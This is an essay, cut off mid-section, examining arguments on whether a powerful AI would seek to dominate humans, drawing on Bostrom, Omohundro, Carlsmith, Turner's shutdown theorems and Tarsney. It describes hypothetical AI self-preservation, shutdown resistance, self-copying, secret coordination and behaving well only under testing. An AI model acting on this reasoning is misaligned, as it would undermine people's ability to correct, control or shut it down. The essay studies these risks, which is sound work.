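# Why a powerful AI or cyborg would or would not seek to dominate humans

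## The question and the motives that could answer it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems seize so much power that humans no longer decide how the world goes. Samuel Butler was writing about the idea in 1863, and Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that at some stage one should expect the machines to take control. Most of the argument since then has been about whether machines could take over. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that much less attention has gone to whether humans would have to lose their power if AI systems gained vast power. Part of that question is whether such a system would have any reason to rule people.

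It isn't obvious that a powerful AI or cyborg would want to dominate humans. An AI can run on many machines at once, as software on servers or inside robot bodies, and each running instance is a *copy*. Copies need electricity and hardware but no food or sleep. A new copy starts with everything the original knew, and it can have the same goal. An agent (anything that chooses its actions to bring about some result) with the resources to make copies at will would have workers, soldiers and followers better suited to it than people are. Human subjects would need farms, housing and guards, and they would be looking for a chance to revolt.

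Bales reaches the same puzzle by considering how capable the AI is. He argues that an AI would be both able to control humans and have much to gain from it only at intermediate levels of capability, which he calls a "Goldilocks zone". A weaker AI couldn't take control, and a stronger one would do every job better than humans and have little to fear from them, so it would gain almost nothing by controlling them. If AI improves gradually, some system should pass through the zone, though it may then become so capable that it loses interest in ruling. Bales also takes seriously the possibility that the zone is empty, because any AI strong enough to rule humans would already be too strong to gain much from it.

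### Four outcomes under one name

"Taking over" runs together at least four things an AI might do about humans:

- It could *dominate* (or *subjugate*) them, which means keeping living people under its control against their will. In the 1966 novel *Colossus*, a defence computer does this to put an end to war.
- It could *displace* them, taking the land, energy or materials they depend on without any aim of controlling them. Stephen Hawking's comparison was with the builder of a hydroelectric dam, who floods an anthill and has nothing against ants.
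- It could kill them. *But why would the AI kill us?* has a sufficiently capable AI take people apart and rearrange their atoms into better trading partners.
- It could leave them alone. Bales imagines AI systems spreading through the Milky Way while humans keep most of the Earth.

*Disempowering* humans means ending their ability to shape their own future, and the first three outcomes can all do that. The fourth is a borderline case. Bales calls it "disenfranchisement", since humans on Earth would have no say in what happens in the rest of the galaxy, but he accepts that some people wouldn't count it as disempowerment.

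These distinctions matter because writers often offer an argument for one outcome as though it supported another. For example, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made the well-known argument that an AI needn't hate you to find a use for your atoms. This is a reason to expect an AI to kill people, but it counts against expecting the AI to rule them, because it can't give orders to people it has killed.

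### Three causes of quarrel, and a fourth

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes argued that people with no government over them fight for three reasons: competition makes them attack for gain, distrust (which he called "diffidence") for safety, and glory for reputation. A machine's possible motives fit the same three categories quite well.

Hobbes's invaders seek two kinds of gain. They want the harvest and the land, and they also want to become masters of the people on it. For an AI, the first kind of gain is land, energy and materials, and the people are simply in the way. The second is human labour, which is a reason to dominate. Not everyone agrees that copies of the AI would make this labour worthless. The writer Gregory Stock argues in Live Science's *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'* that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would keep people around because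 they are so useful to it.

An AI might also seek power over humans for safety, because they might switch it off or build a second AI to compete with it. (Labour and threat are also the two reasons Bales gives for an AI to want power over humans.) Hobbes thought that the reasonable response to distrust was to strike first and go on mastering others until no one left was strong enough to be dangerous. But his argument assumes that people are roughly equal. The weakest man can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others, so even the strongest has reason to be afraid. An AI with an army of copies might not be that vulnerable. It would have most reason to subdue humans early on, when they could still hurt it, but that's also when the attempt would be most likely to fail.

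Reputation is the least practical of the three. Hobbes says men fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion" because each wants others to value him as highly as he values himself. He also describes people who go on conquering after they are safe, "taking pleasure in contemplating their own power in the acts of conquest". Both are cases of wanting to rule for its own sake, and for a ruler with that motive, obedient machines may be no substitute for human subjects. Hobbes adds that people who would be content with modest holdings have to expand as well, or the lovers of conquest will eventually overrun them. The same reasoning applies to a world with several powerful AIs.

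There is a fourth possible source, which Hobbes did not need to consider. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, and so learn to imitate the people and characters in it. A *persona* is a humanlike character that a model has learned this way and can act out. A model acting out a tyrant might try to rule people without wanting their obedience for any further purpose.

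Fiction shaped that character. The word "robot" entered science fiction through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), in which manufactured workers revolt and kill most of humanity. In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep humans in tanks as a source of power. Their motive is gain, but it makes little sense, because a human body takes in more energy as food than anyone could draw from it. Stories like these are poor evidence about what a machine would want, but they are part of the writing that language models learn from, so they could influence how those models behave.

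The motives differ in how much use they have for living, controlled humans:

| Motive | What the agent is after | Would ruling humans supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (labour) | Work | Yes, while people do some jobs better or more cheaply than copies |
| Gain (resources) | Land, energy, materials | Hardly; displacing people is more direct |
| Safety | No attack, no shutdown, no rival AI | Yes, but so might killing, disarming or a treaty |
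| Reputation | Submission or esteem | Yes, and the dead can't supply it |
| Copied from text | Whatever the character wants | Only if the character is a ruler |

### Goals and what follows from them

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps with a final goal, as most people want money. If an agent wants to rule humans for gain or safety, ruling is an instrumental goal, and the agent will drop it as soon as it finds a better means. Reputation, in the wide sense used above, makes ruling a final goal, so no easier substitute will satisfy the agent. A persona can involve either kind of goal.

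Two claims about goals come up throughout the debate, and their usual wording comes from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with "more or less any final goal". By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which can serve any end. His examples are an AI that only wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one that calculates digits of pi forever. An artificial mind needn't care about reputation, group loyalty or its own survival for their own sake.

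The thesis is about which minds are possible, and an AI that loves power is as possible as one that wants to count grains of sand. It therefore doesn't imply that a clever machine won't want to rule, though people sometimes read it that way. Bostrom did think that a simple goal would be easier to build than a humanlike one, but he wrote that in 2012, before language models trained on human writing came into wide use. It's now less clear which kind of motive developers are more likely to produce by accident.

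The second claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals. Bostrom counts a goal as shared in this way if its "attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Control over people is not among them. Bostrom brings humans into the argument at the end, as possible threats and as physical matter, and says the agent would have reason to eliminate threats.

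Bales explains the gap by distinguishing *power-to*, the capacity to get things done, from *power-over*, the ability to make someone else do what they otherwise wouldn't. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to, which one agent can gain without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich while the patients become healthier. Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power-over. Getting from instrumental convergence to domination therefore takes an extra premise about what controlling humans would be good for.

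Both theses have critics. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, used four considerations to look for weaknesses in them. One was moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, which a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover and obey. Another was the messiness of human motives.

An AI is *misaligned* if it has goals that its makers did not intend and would not endorse. The question mainly concerns misaligned systems, though an obedient AI could also help a human ruler dominate everyone else. A *cyborg*, a human mind joined to machine parts or machine resources, raises a different problem because we already know it starts with humanlike motives. Bostrom makes a similar point about a digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit the original's motives and keep some of them after becoming superintelligent, although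 the copying or later upgrades could also corrupt them.

### What the puzzle takes for granted

The phrase "given the resources such an agent could command" contains four assumptions: that the agent has lasting goals, can defeat humans, is self-sufficient, and can trust its copies. The answer depends on each of them. If all four hold, human labour and human resistance no longer matter much, which leaves displacement and the love of ruling as the most likely reasons for harm.

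Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written on AI risk, argued in a 2025 essay that an AI has reason to seek power only if its goals extend far enough into the future for it to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish a piece of code may have no time to break into extra computers, even if they would help a lot. Bales similarly contrasts an AI that must advise on one stock trade within the next minute with an AI that must make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how. The first has no use for an army or for control over people. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial argument for building systems with unlimited time horizons, but he expects companies to want some systems with fairly long ones, such as an AI that helps a firm grow over five years.

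The second assumption, that the agent can defeat humans, does more work than it seems to. Carlsmith compares an AI's choice with that of an employee who could try to steal $10 million from her company. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and if she does she will spend her life on the run. Her decision depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she dreads getting caught. A rough way to write this down is that the attempt is worth making when

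p × S + (1 − p) × F > N

where p is the chance of success, S the value of succeeding (less whatever she dislikes about the means), F the value of failing and N the value of carrying on as before. Suppose an AI rates success at 100, failure at 0 and peaceful cooperation at 80. It should then attack only if its chance of winning is above 80 per cent. If victory is certain, F drops out, and the slightest preference for S over N is enough. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an essay by Carlsmith from 2024, argues that the classic case for AI danger leans heavily on that easy version. He also warns that real systems may not decide by anything like expected value. Once victory is uncertain, humans have something to bargain with. They are also frightening again, so the motive of safety comes back at the same moment as the reason to keep the peace.

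*Self-sufficient* means able to keep running and growing with no human labour, from power stations to chip factories. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* puts the robotic infrastructure needed at something comparable to the whole world economy. An AI that could win a war before it had built all this would still need people to keep its infrastructure running. Domination makes the most sense in this case, although hiring people might work as well. Čapek anticipated the problem in a 1920 play, in which robots kill nearly everyone and then find that nobody left alive knows how to make more robots.

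The last consideration is whether copies of an AI can trust each other. Bostrom observes that for software able to copy itself exactly, the survival of any one body or program may matter little as long as the goal carries on. On that view, a thousand copies with one goal are more like one agent than a thousand rivals. But he also allows that a superintelligence with no outside competitors might, if unsure of its own stability, avoid technologies that could make it break apart. If copies can turn on each other, the agent faces opponents as strong as itself, and Hobbes's rough equality then holds among the machines. Humans could then matter for reasons other than their labour. Bales notes that where several AI systems compete for power, people might ally with some of them against the others, and an AI in that position could want humans as willing partners, or want to conscript them before a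 rival does.

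## The case that it would, because power helps with almost any goal

The best-known argument that an AI would take power from humans assumes only that the AI has a goal and can plan. It doesn't need feelings about humans or a love of power. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he imagined a robot whose only purpose is to play chess. Without special precautions, he thought, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. Nobody would have to program in this behavior, because the robot can't win games while it is off and would win more of them with more computing power.

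Bostrom extends this reasoning from chess to almost anything with his five shared instrumental goals. The least intuitive is probably keeping one's final goals unchanged. His stock example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. If someone rewrote it to want as few as possible, there would be fewer paperclips. The AI judges the rewrite by its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

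The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that is told to prove a mathematical conjecture and turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chances. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses the story to argue that an AI could do this without "ill will" or "evil intent". It is searching for the plan most likely to produce a proof, and a plan that leaves people some resources for other purposes is slightly less likely to work. The AI may know that people would object, but this changes its plans only if its goal gives their objections some weight.

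An AI could also gain power by copying itself. A copy on a distant server is a backup, and every extra copy is another worker for the same goal. Turner gives the ability to run on thousands of machines at once, with a copy always surviving somewhere, as one reason not to dismiss an AI takeover as ridiculous. But each copy has to run on something, and people currently own the chips, the power stations and the land. An AI that can multiply has more reason to take things from humans than one that can't, because, as Turner puts it, "there are only so many resources to go around".

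### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the argument into premises so that people could put a probability on each. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power today, such as science, engineering, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and the model is reasonably accurate about what power over people would let them do. Carlsmith's premises are that, by 2070:

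1. It will be possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that have a very large impact (for example, more than $1 trillion of damage in total).
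5. This will grow until almost all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, which means that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise is conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith's overall estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises. In Carlsmith's version, if a system plans strategically towards a goal its designers didn't intend, we should by default expect it to seek power, because power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. The more options it has, the more likely one of them leads to something it wants. He thinks "options-seeking" might be a less misleading name than "power-seeking".

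Not all misaligned behaviour involves seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid whose designers want it to supply two towns, but which in certain storms supplies only one. People could die, but the AI wouldn't gain anything. It would be seeking power if it broke into outside computers to find better ways of getting electricity to that one town, or if it fought attempts to take the grid away from it.

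Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include making backup copies, training new AI systems and secretly coordinating with other AIs. He adds that an agent's reasons for protecting itself are also reasons to protect any agent with similar enough goals, including its own copies. He also lists ways an AI might use or influence people, such as manipulating their politics, getting them to do things for it, or making them more reliant on it. These examples are the closest to domination, but they are no more central to his argument than stealing computing time.

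Some evidence comes from a simple experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space containing blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. The seekers then learned to get over the barricade with a ramp, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith points out that the hiders had no obvious use for the ramp themselves and took it because their opponents could use it. An AI might take things from people for the same reason. But he warns that it isn't clear how much planning these agents did, and nobody was trying to discourage them from grabbing things.

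One objection is that people are intelligent and make plans, yet most don't try to take over the world. Carlsmith answers that this is largely because of their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because they would probably fail, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. People also have moral limits that they care about for their own sake. But if circumstances matter this much, a planner's ambitions should grow as power becomes easier to get, which is worrying if the planner can copy itself.

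Others object that evolution gave humans their taste for power and that AI has a different history. Carlsmith thinks some versions of this objection miss the argument, which depends on the usefulness of power, not on AI resembling humans. He takes more seriously the version that developers, unlike evolution, can deliberately train a system to avoid power-seeking plans, and that this may turn out to be fairly easy. He suspects it would be a "delicate dance", since the system would have to understand the world well enough to see that power would help, and then consistently ignore that fact. He also lists this part of the argument among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

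### A theorem about shutdown

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the claim that power helps with almost any goal. They used Markov decision processes, a standard model of agents that act for reward. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action moves the agent to a new state, possibly with randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. They hold the world fixed, vary the reward function, and work out which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

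Suppose, for example, that an AI must either accept shutdown or stay on. Shutdown leads to one permanent outcome, Off. Staying on lets the AI choose one of three permanent outcomes, A, B and C. Its goal consists of a reward for each of the four outcomes, say 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to assign these numbers. In six of them, Off gets the 10, so the AI does best by shutting down. In the other eighteen, the 10 goes to A, B or C, so the AI does best by staying on. Staying on is therefore best for three goals in four, even though the AI places no value on survival itself.

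The same result comes from swapping rewards. Take any goal that favours Off and exchange Off's reward with A's, B's or C's. Each exchange produces a different goal that favours staying on, so there are three such goals for every one that favours shutdown. If staying on leads to n outcomes, then

share of goals that favour staying on = n / (n + 1)

That is 90 per cent for nine outcomes and 99.9 per cent for 999. The result holds for any way of assigning rewards at random that treats all outcomes alike and never produces a tie for first place.

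The original theorem guarantees only that at least as many goals favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a ratio of n to one when the larger set contains n copies of the smaller one. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player can die to a ghost or survive to eat either a cherry or an apple. For every goal that makes dying best, two make surviving best.

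Turner and colleagues also measure power directly. The power of a state is roughly the reward an agent could expect from that state onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions and assuming that it acts optimally for each:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state, and γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count. V* is the total discounted reward under the best policy. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

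If each reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an AI that is off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An AI about to choose between A, B and C has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. This 3/4 is an amount of reward, and a different spread of rewards would change it. The share of goals, which is also three in four, would stay the same.

Even in the model, more power isn't always the better choice. Turner and colleagues built an environment in which the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of goals, because it is a detour for most of them.

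### What the theorem assumes

"Most" here means most goals when every rearrangement of the rewards is counted equally. Developers don't choose goals by randomly rearranging rewards, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the three-in-four figure is not the probability that an actual AI would resist shutdown. The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that adding enough harmless states reachable after shutdown would reverse the result.

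The shutdown result also depends on patience, since it is about agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In the four-outcome example, an agent that cared only about its next reward would have no general tendency to prefer staying on, because it wouldn't look ahead to A, B and C. This agrees with Carlsmith's point that an AI has a reason to seek power only if its goals reach far enough into the future.

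The theorem also assumes that the agent acts optimally in a finite world it can fully observe. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the optimality assumption. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another. They proved that when there are several ways to redirect an agent towards a larger set of outcomes for each way of keeping it in a smaller set, most settings will send it to the larger set. An agent that picks outcomes at random qualifies, but one that always makes the same choice whatever its settings doesn't.

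Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game full of traps and locked rooms. An older learning algorithm called DQN explores so poorly that it never learns to leave the first room, whatever it is rewarded for. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better. Since far more final screens lie outside the first room than inside it, they argue that an algorithm able to reach those screens will leave the room under most reward functions. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect by changing the reward, in which case the tendency to seek power would grow with ability.

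The argument is weak where it moves from reward to goals. Developers use reward as a signal to shape a system during training, but the trained system needn't care about reward. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this, and to reach conclusions about real AI they have to speculate that different rewards would instil different goals. Their result also doesn't apply to a system that can't be retargeted, and they don't consider power-seeking worrying in a system whose goals match human interests.

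### Power as a set of reachable lotteries

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks these theorems depend too heavily on their settings, which assume that an agent adds up rewards over time in a particular kind of environment. His 2025 paper *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses decision trees instead. An agent moves along the branches of a tree until it reaches a final outcome, choosing the branch at some forks while chance decides at others. A strategy specifies in advance what the agent will do at every fork where it has a choice. Each strategy gives every outcome a probability, and a list of such probabilities is called a *lottery*.

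An agent's power is then the range of lotteries it can reach. Suppose a poor agent can raise the chance of some outcome to at most 30 per cent, but with more money could raise it to 60. With the money, it can still choose 30 per cent, and it can also choose lotteries it couldn't reach before.

Tarsney assumes that an agent has a utility function, which gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and that it picks the strategy with the highest expected utility. To represent our ignorance of its goals, he treats the utility function as drawn at random, under three conditions. The draw must be impartial between outcomes, so that swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely function. It can't rule out any range of utility functions in advance. And it must have zero chance of producing an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. He makes no further assumptions about how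 the utilities are distributed or whether those of different outcomes are independent.

This lets him distinguish three strengths of instrumental convergence. Suppose a random agent has to choose between two positions, one of which offers more power. Power is *weakly* convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose it, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. The claim has to be true for every draw that meets the three conditions.

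Whether it is true depends on what "more power" means, and Tarsney tries four definitions:

| Definition | One position has more power than another if ... | Strongest convergence proved |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers every lottery the other does, and some extra ones | Strict |
| Interiority | it extends the other's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | Weak |
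| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | Strict |

With inclusion, the more powerful position offers every lottery the other one does, so the agent can't lose by choosing it. It may not gain either. If its favourite lottery is available in both positions, it is indifferent and chooses at random. But some agents will like one of the extra lotteries best, so overall, agents are more likely to choose the more powerful position.

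Suppose every lottery over outcomes available to an agent in a weaker position lies in the interior of the set available in a stronger one. Then whatever lottery the agent would pick in the weaker position, the stronger one offers a slightly better version, with a little probability moved from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more. Any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will therefore choose the stronger position. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

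Tarsney uses these two definitions to recover several of Omohundro's and Bostrom's instrumental goals. Survival gives an agent more power because a destroyed agent is stuck with whatever happens next, while a surviving one could probably get the same chances of each outcome by doing nothing, and has other options too. Free information also helps, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money, energy and computing power come close to interiority, since they make an agent better at almost anything, although treating them as useful for every end is an idealisation.

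In practice most choices close off something. An AI that spends a year building robots can't spend the same year on mathematics, so neither plan includes everything the other offers. Tarsney's other two definitions try to deal with this by ignoring which outcomes an agent can reach and looking only at how wide its range is. But then an agent may no longer be more likely to choose the position with more power. He gives this example:

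| Choice | Chance of outcome 1 | Chance of outcome 2 | Chance of outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Down, first lottery | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Down, second lottery | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down gives the agent a choice of lotteries, while going up gives it only one. If outcomes 1 and 2 trade labels, the lottery behind Up is also one of those behind Down, so Down has more power by permuted inclusion. But outcome 3 has the same chance in every lottery, so the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and down if it prefers outcome 2. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so the extra choice does not make it more likely to go down.

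Permuted interiority does better, because it gives the wider range of options something to spare in every direction, so a random agent is more likely than not to choose that range. But an agent will still choose a few options it likes over many it dislikes.

### Why no complete ranking by power can work

All four definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked. A measure of power would be more useful if it ranked every position and random agents always favoured the higher-ranked one, but Tarsney proves that no such measure exists.

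His proof compares two kinds of control over four possible outcomes. With the first, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a 1/3 chance each. With the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a 1/6 chance each.

An agent that is *easy to please* gives one outcome a utility of 0 and the other three a utility of 1. It prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which brings its expected utility to 1, because raising the chance of a good one would bring it to only 5/6. An agent that is *hard to please* gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0. It does better by raising the chance of its favourite, which gives it an expected utility of 1/2, than by ruling out another outcome, which gives it 1/3. With n outcomes, the easy-to-please agent gets 1 from ruling one out and (n + 1)/(n + 2) from raising the chance of one,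 while the hard-to-please agent gets 1/(n − 1) and 3/(n + 2).

Agents can be drawn at random in a way that treats all outcomes alike but still produces almost only easy-to-please agents, or almost only hard-to-please ones. In the first case, nearly all of them will choose to rule an outcome out, and in the second, nearly all will choose to make one more likely. So whichever position is ranked higher, some permissible draw makes agents far more likely to choose the other. Ranking the two equally doesn't work either, because a random agent would then have to be equally likely to choose each.

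Whether an AI would seek to dominate humans depends on what it wants, not only on whether it finds power useful. An AI that is satisfied with almost anything except being shut down might want only protection. One that values only a particular use of most of the planet's matter would want the means to bring that about. Both would be seeking power, but there may be no fact about which is seeking more.

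### Near-total power

The gaps in the ranking matter much less if an agent could gain what Tarsney calls *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Easy-to-please and hard-to-please agents want different partial powers, but absolute power includes all of them. An agent that maximises expected utility would never prefer an alternative to absolute power, and would find most alternatives strictly worse. If it would otherwise have little influence, it might accept large sacrifices or risks to gain absolute power.

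Nobody will ever have complete control over outcomes. But expected utility changes smoothly as the set of available lotteries changes, so being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about AIs with a good chance of getting near-absolute power, and not very informative about AIs in a world with many competing powers, like the present human one, where even the strongest can't hope for such power and where pursuing power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life.

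An AI that can produce workers and soldiers at will, and faces no other AI of similar strength, is much closer to Tarsney's favourable case than any human ruler has been. The ability to build an army of copies seemed to remove the reason for taking over, but it would also make total power a realistic prospect. The prediction becomes much weaker if the copies split into factions.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, or who would lose a lot by seeking power. The size of this exception depends on how hard the agent is to please. On the scale used earlier, with success at 100 and failure at 0, a hard-to-please AI that rates peaceful cooperation at 5 should try to take power even with a 6 per cent chance of winning, while an easy-to-please one that rates it at 95 should wait until it is almost certain to win.

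These agents still have random goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that real ones would. Developers might give AIs values that make them uninterested in power, and he considers it unclear whether reliable alignment will be hard. An AI might also dislike seeking power for its own sake, and so could turn down even absolute power. He argues that if we know nothing about an agent, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for power, so the average tendency to seek power could survive. But we would know something about an AI that people had deliberately trained. He concludes that the thesis contains "a non-trivial grain of truth".

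### From more options to ruling people

These proofs don't refer to people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they say there is no formal understanding yet of whether, when or why seeking power means disempowering others. Tarsney also leaves the question open, and gives an example in which one agent's power takes nothing from anyone else. If a group of friends ordering a pizza are all so deferential that they would go along with any topping someone suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza.

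People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. If an AI wants to cover a continent with data centres and the people living there want to keep it, the AI can count on getting its way only if they can't stop it. With an added premise about conflicting goals, the argument therefore supports human disempowerment, not just power-seeking in general. Carlsmith's fifth premise also goes no further than disempowerment. But humanity would be just as disempowered if it were extinct, and in 2022 Turner put the chance of unaligned AI wiping out humanity within fifty years at roughly 70 per cent.

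The appeal to options doesn't settle whether an AI would do better to rule people or kill them. If ruling took no resources, it would offer every lottery that killing does and others besides, because a ruler can still kill its subjects later but no one can bring back the dead. But keeping subjects uses resources that the AI could use for something else, so neither choice includes everything the other offers, and Tarsney's inclusion test doesn't rank them. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, makes a related point against the whole argument, which is that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

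An AI could also have the power to rule humans without using it. Near-absolute power over the world includes the ability to make people obey, just as it includes the ability to drain the Mediterranean. An AI that could subdue humans whenever it liked, but left them alone, would have all the options of one that already ruled them.

To reach domination, the argument needs the extra premise that controlling living people gets the agent something it couldn't get as easily by using copies, killing people, driving them off or making a deal with them. Tarsney mentions one possibility in his list of ways an AI's search for power could end in catastrophe. The AI might try to secure its position by "wiping us out or enslaving us", so that humans could never threaten it. The threat gives the AI a reason to do either, and its choice would depend on whether it has any use for the survivors.

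## The case that it would not, because intelligence brings no wish to rule

People who doubt that an AI would want power over humans usually give one of two reasons. Some say the wish to dominate comes from evolution, which machines never went through. Others make an argument that is much harder to answer. They accept that power would be useful to an AI but deny that this would lead the AI to seek it.

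### Dominance as a product of evolution

In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Shermer (2017) quotes this approvingly in *Apocalypse A.I*, along with Pinker's suggestion that AI might just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

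The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun set out the argument more fully in their 2019 *Scientific American* article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They define intelligence as the ability to gain knowledge and skills and use them to pursue a goal, and say that it doesn't supply the goal. Intelligence can help an animal dominate others without creating the wish to do so, just as horns can help it in a fight. They say we tend to assume that intelligence and dominance go together because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise in rank and have offspring.

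Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other clever animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and males sometimes fight over females, but the females don't seek dominance. The comparison between the sexes is useful because males and females of one species are presumably about equally intelligent. Zador and LeCun conclude that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest, but give no evidence for this.

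Zador and LeCun think an AI's intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it, because AI never had to evolve a survival instinct. This is the weakest step in their argument, because the AI may end up with goals other than the ones we set. The elephants show that an intelligent creature needn't want to dominate, but the orthogonality thesis already allows for that, and equally for a machine that enjoys ruling.

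### Domestication

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks AI systems will go through natural selection. Competing companies and armed forces keep the systems that help them win and abandon the rest. If this works like selection among animals, AI could become selfish for the same reason animals did.

Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a more recent essay, answers Hendrycks by comparing AI to dogs. Breeders don't let aggressive dogs reproduce, so most breeds are friendly. On this account, an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and house cats, which mostly choose their own mates, are only partly domesticated. People still decide which AI systems to build and release, and customers want friendly ones, so selection favours docile systems. The essay's ideal is an AI as willing to be switched off as the cow in Douglas Adams's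 *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* is to be eaten.

The essay accepts that someone could breed a dangerous AI. Its example comes from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who imagined a walled park where millions of robots fight for control of a factory and the winners make more of their own kind.

This is a better argument than the one about elephants, because it concerns how people make AI. But an AI that can copy itself at will is feral by the essay's own test. Copying need not make it selfish, since selection can't favor one exact copy over another, but humans would no longer control what it became. The essay also quotes Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", which is as true of AI companies as it is of breeders. A company that discards every system that misbehaves in testing will keep those with good motives and any that behave well only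 during tests.

### A motive without a drive

The usual reply to the evolutionary argument is that an agent can seek power without a drive to do so. Omohundro's chess robot has no ancestors or hormones, but it still resists being turned off. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an AI that wants only to calculate pi. It may cooperate with people for as long as this gets it more digits. But even if its attitude to people never changes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", in Bostrom's words, if it ever expected to get more digits by destroying humanity.

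This reply refutes the claim that an AI without evolved drives would have no reason to take power. It doesn't show that the AI would want to rule for the sake of ruling, and Pinker, Zador and LeCun may well be right that it wouldn't. If so, an AI built from scratch would have only two of Hobbes's three causes of quarrel, gain and safety, and not the third, reputation. Gain and safety would give an agent with an army of copies more reason to displace or disarm people than to rule them.

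With a cyborg, the evolutionary argument points the other way, because its human mind did come from natural selection.

### Useful, but not pursued

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals. He thinks that the case for AI catastrophe needs a much stronger claim, and he separates three claims that people tend to run together:

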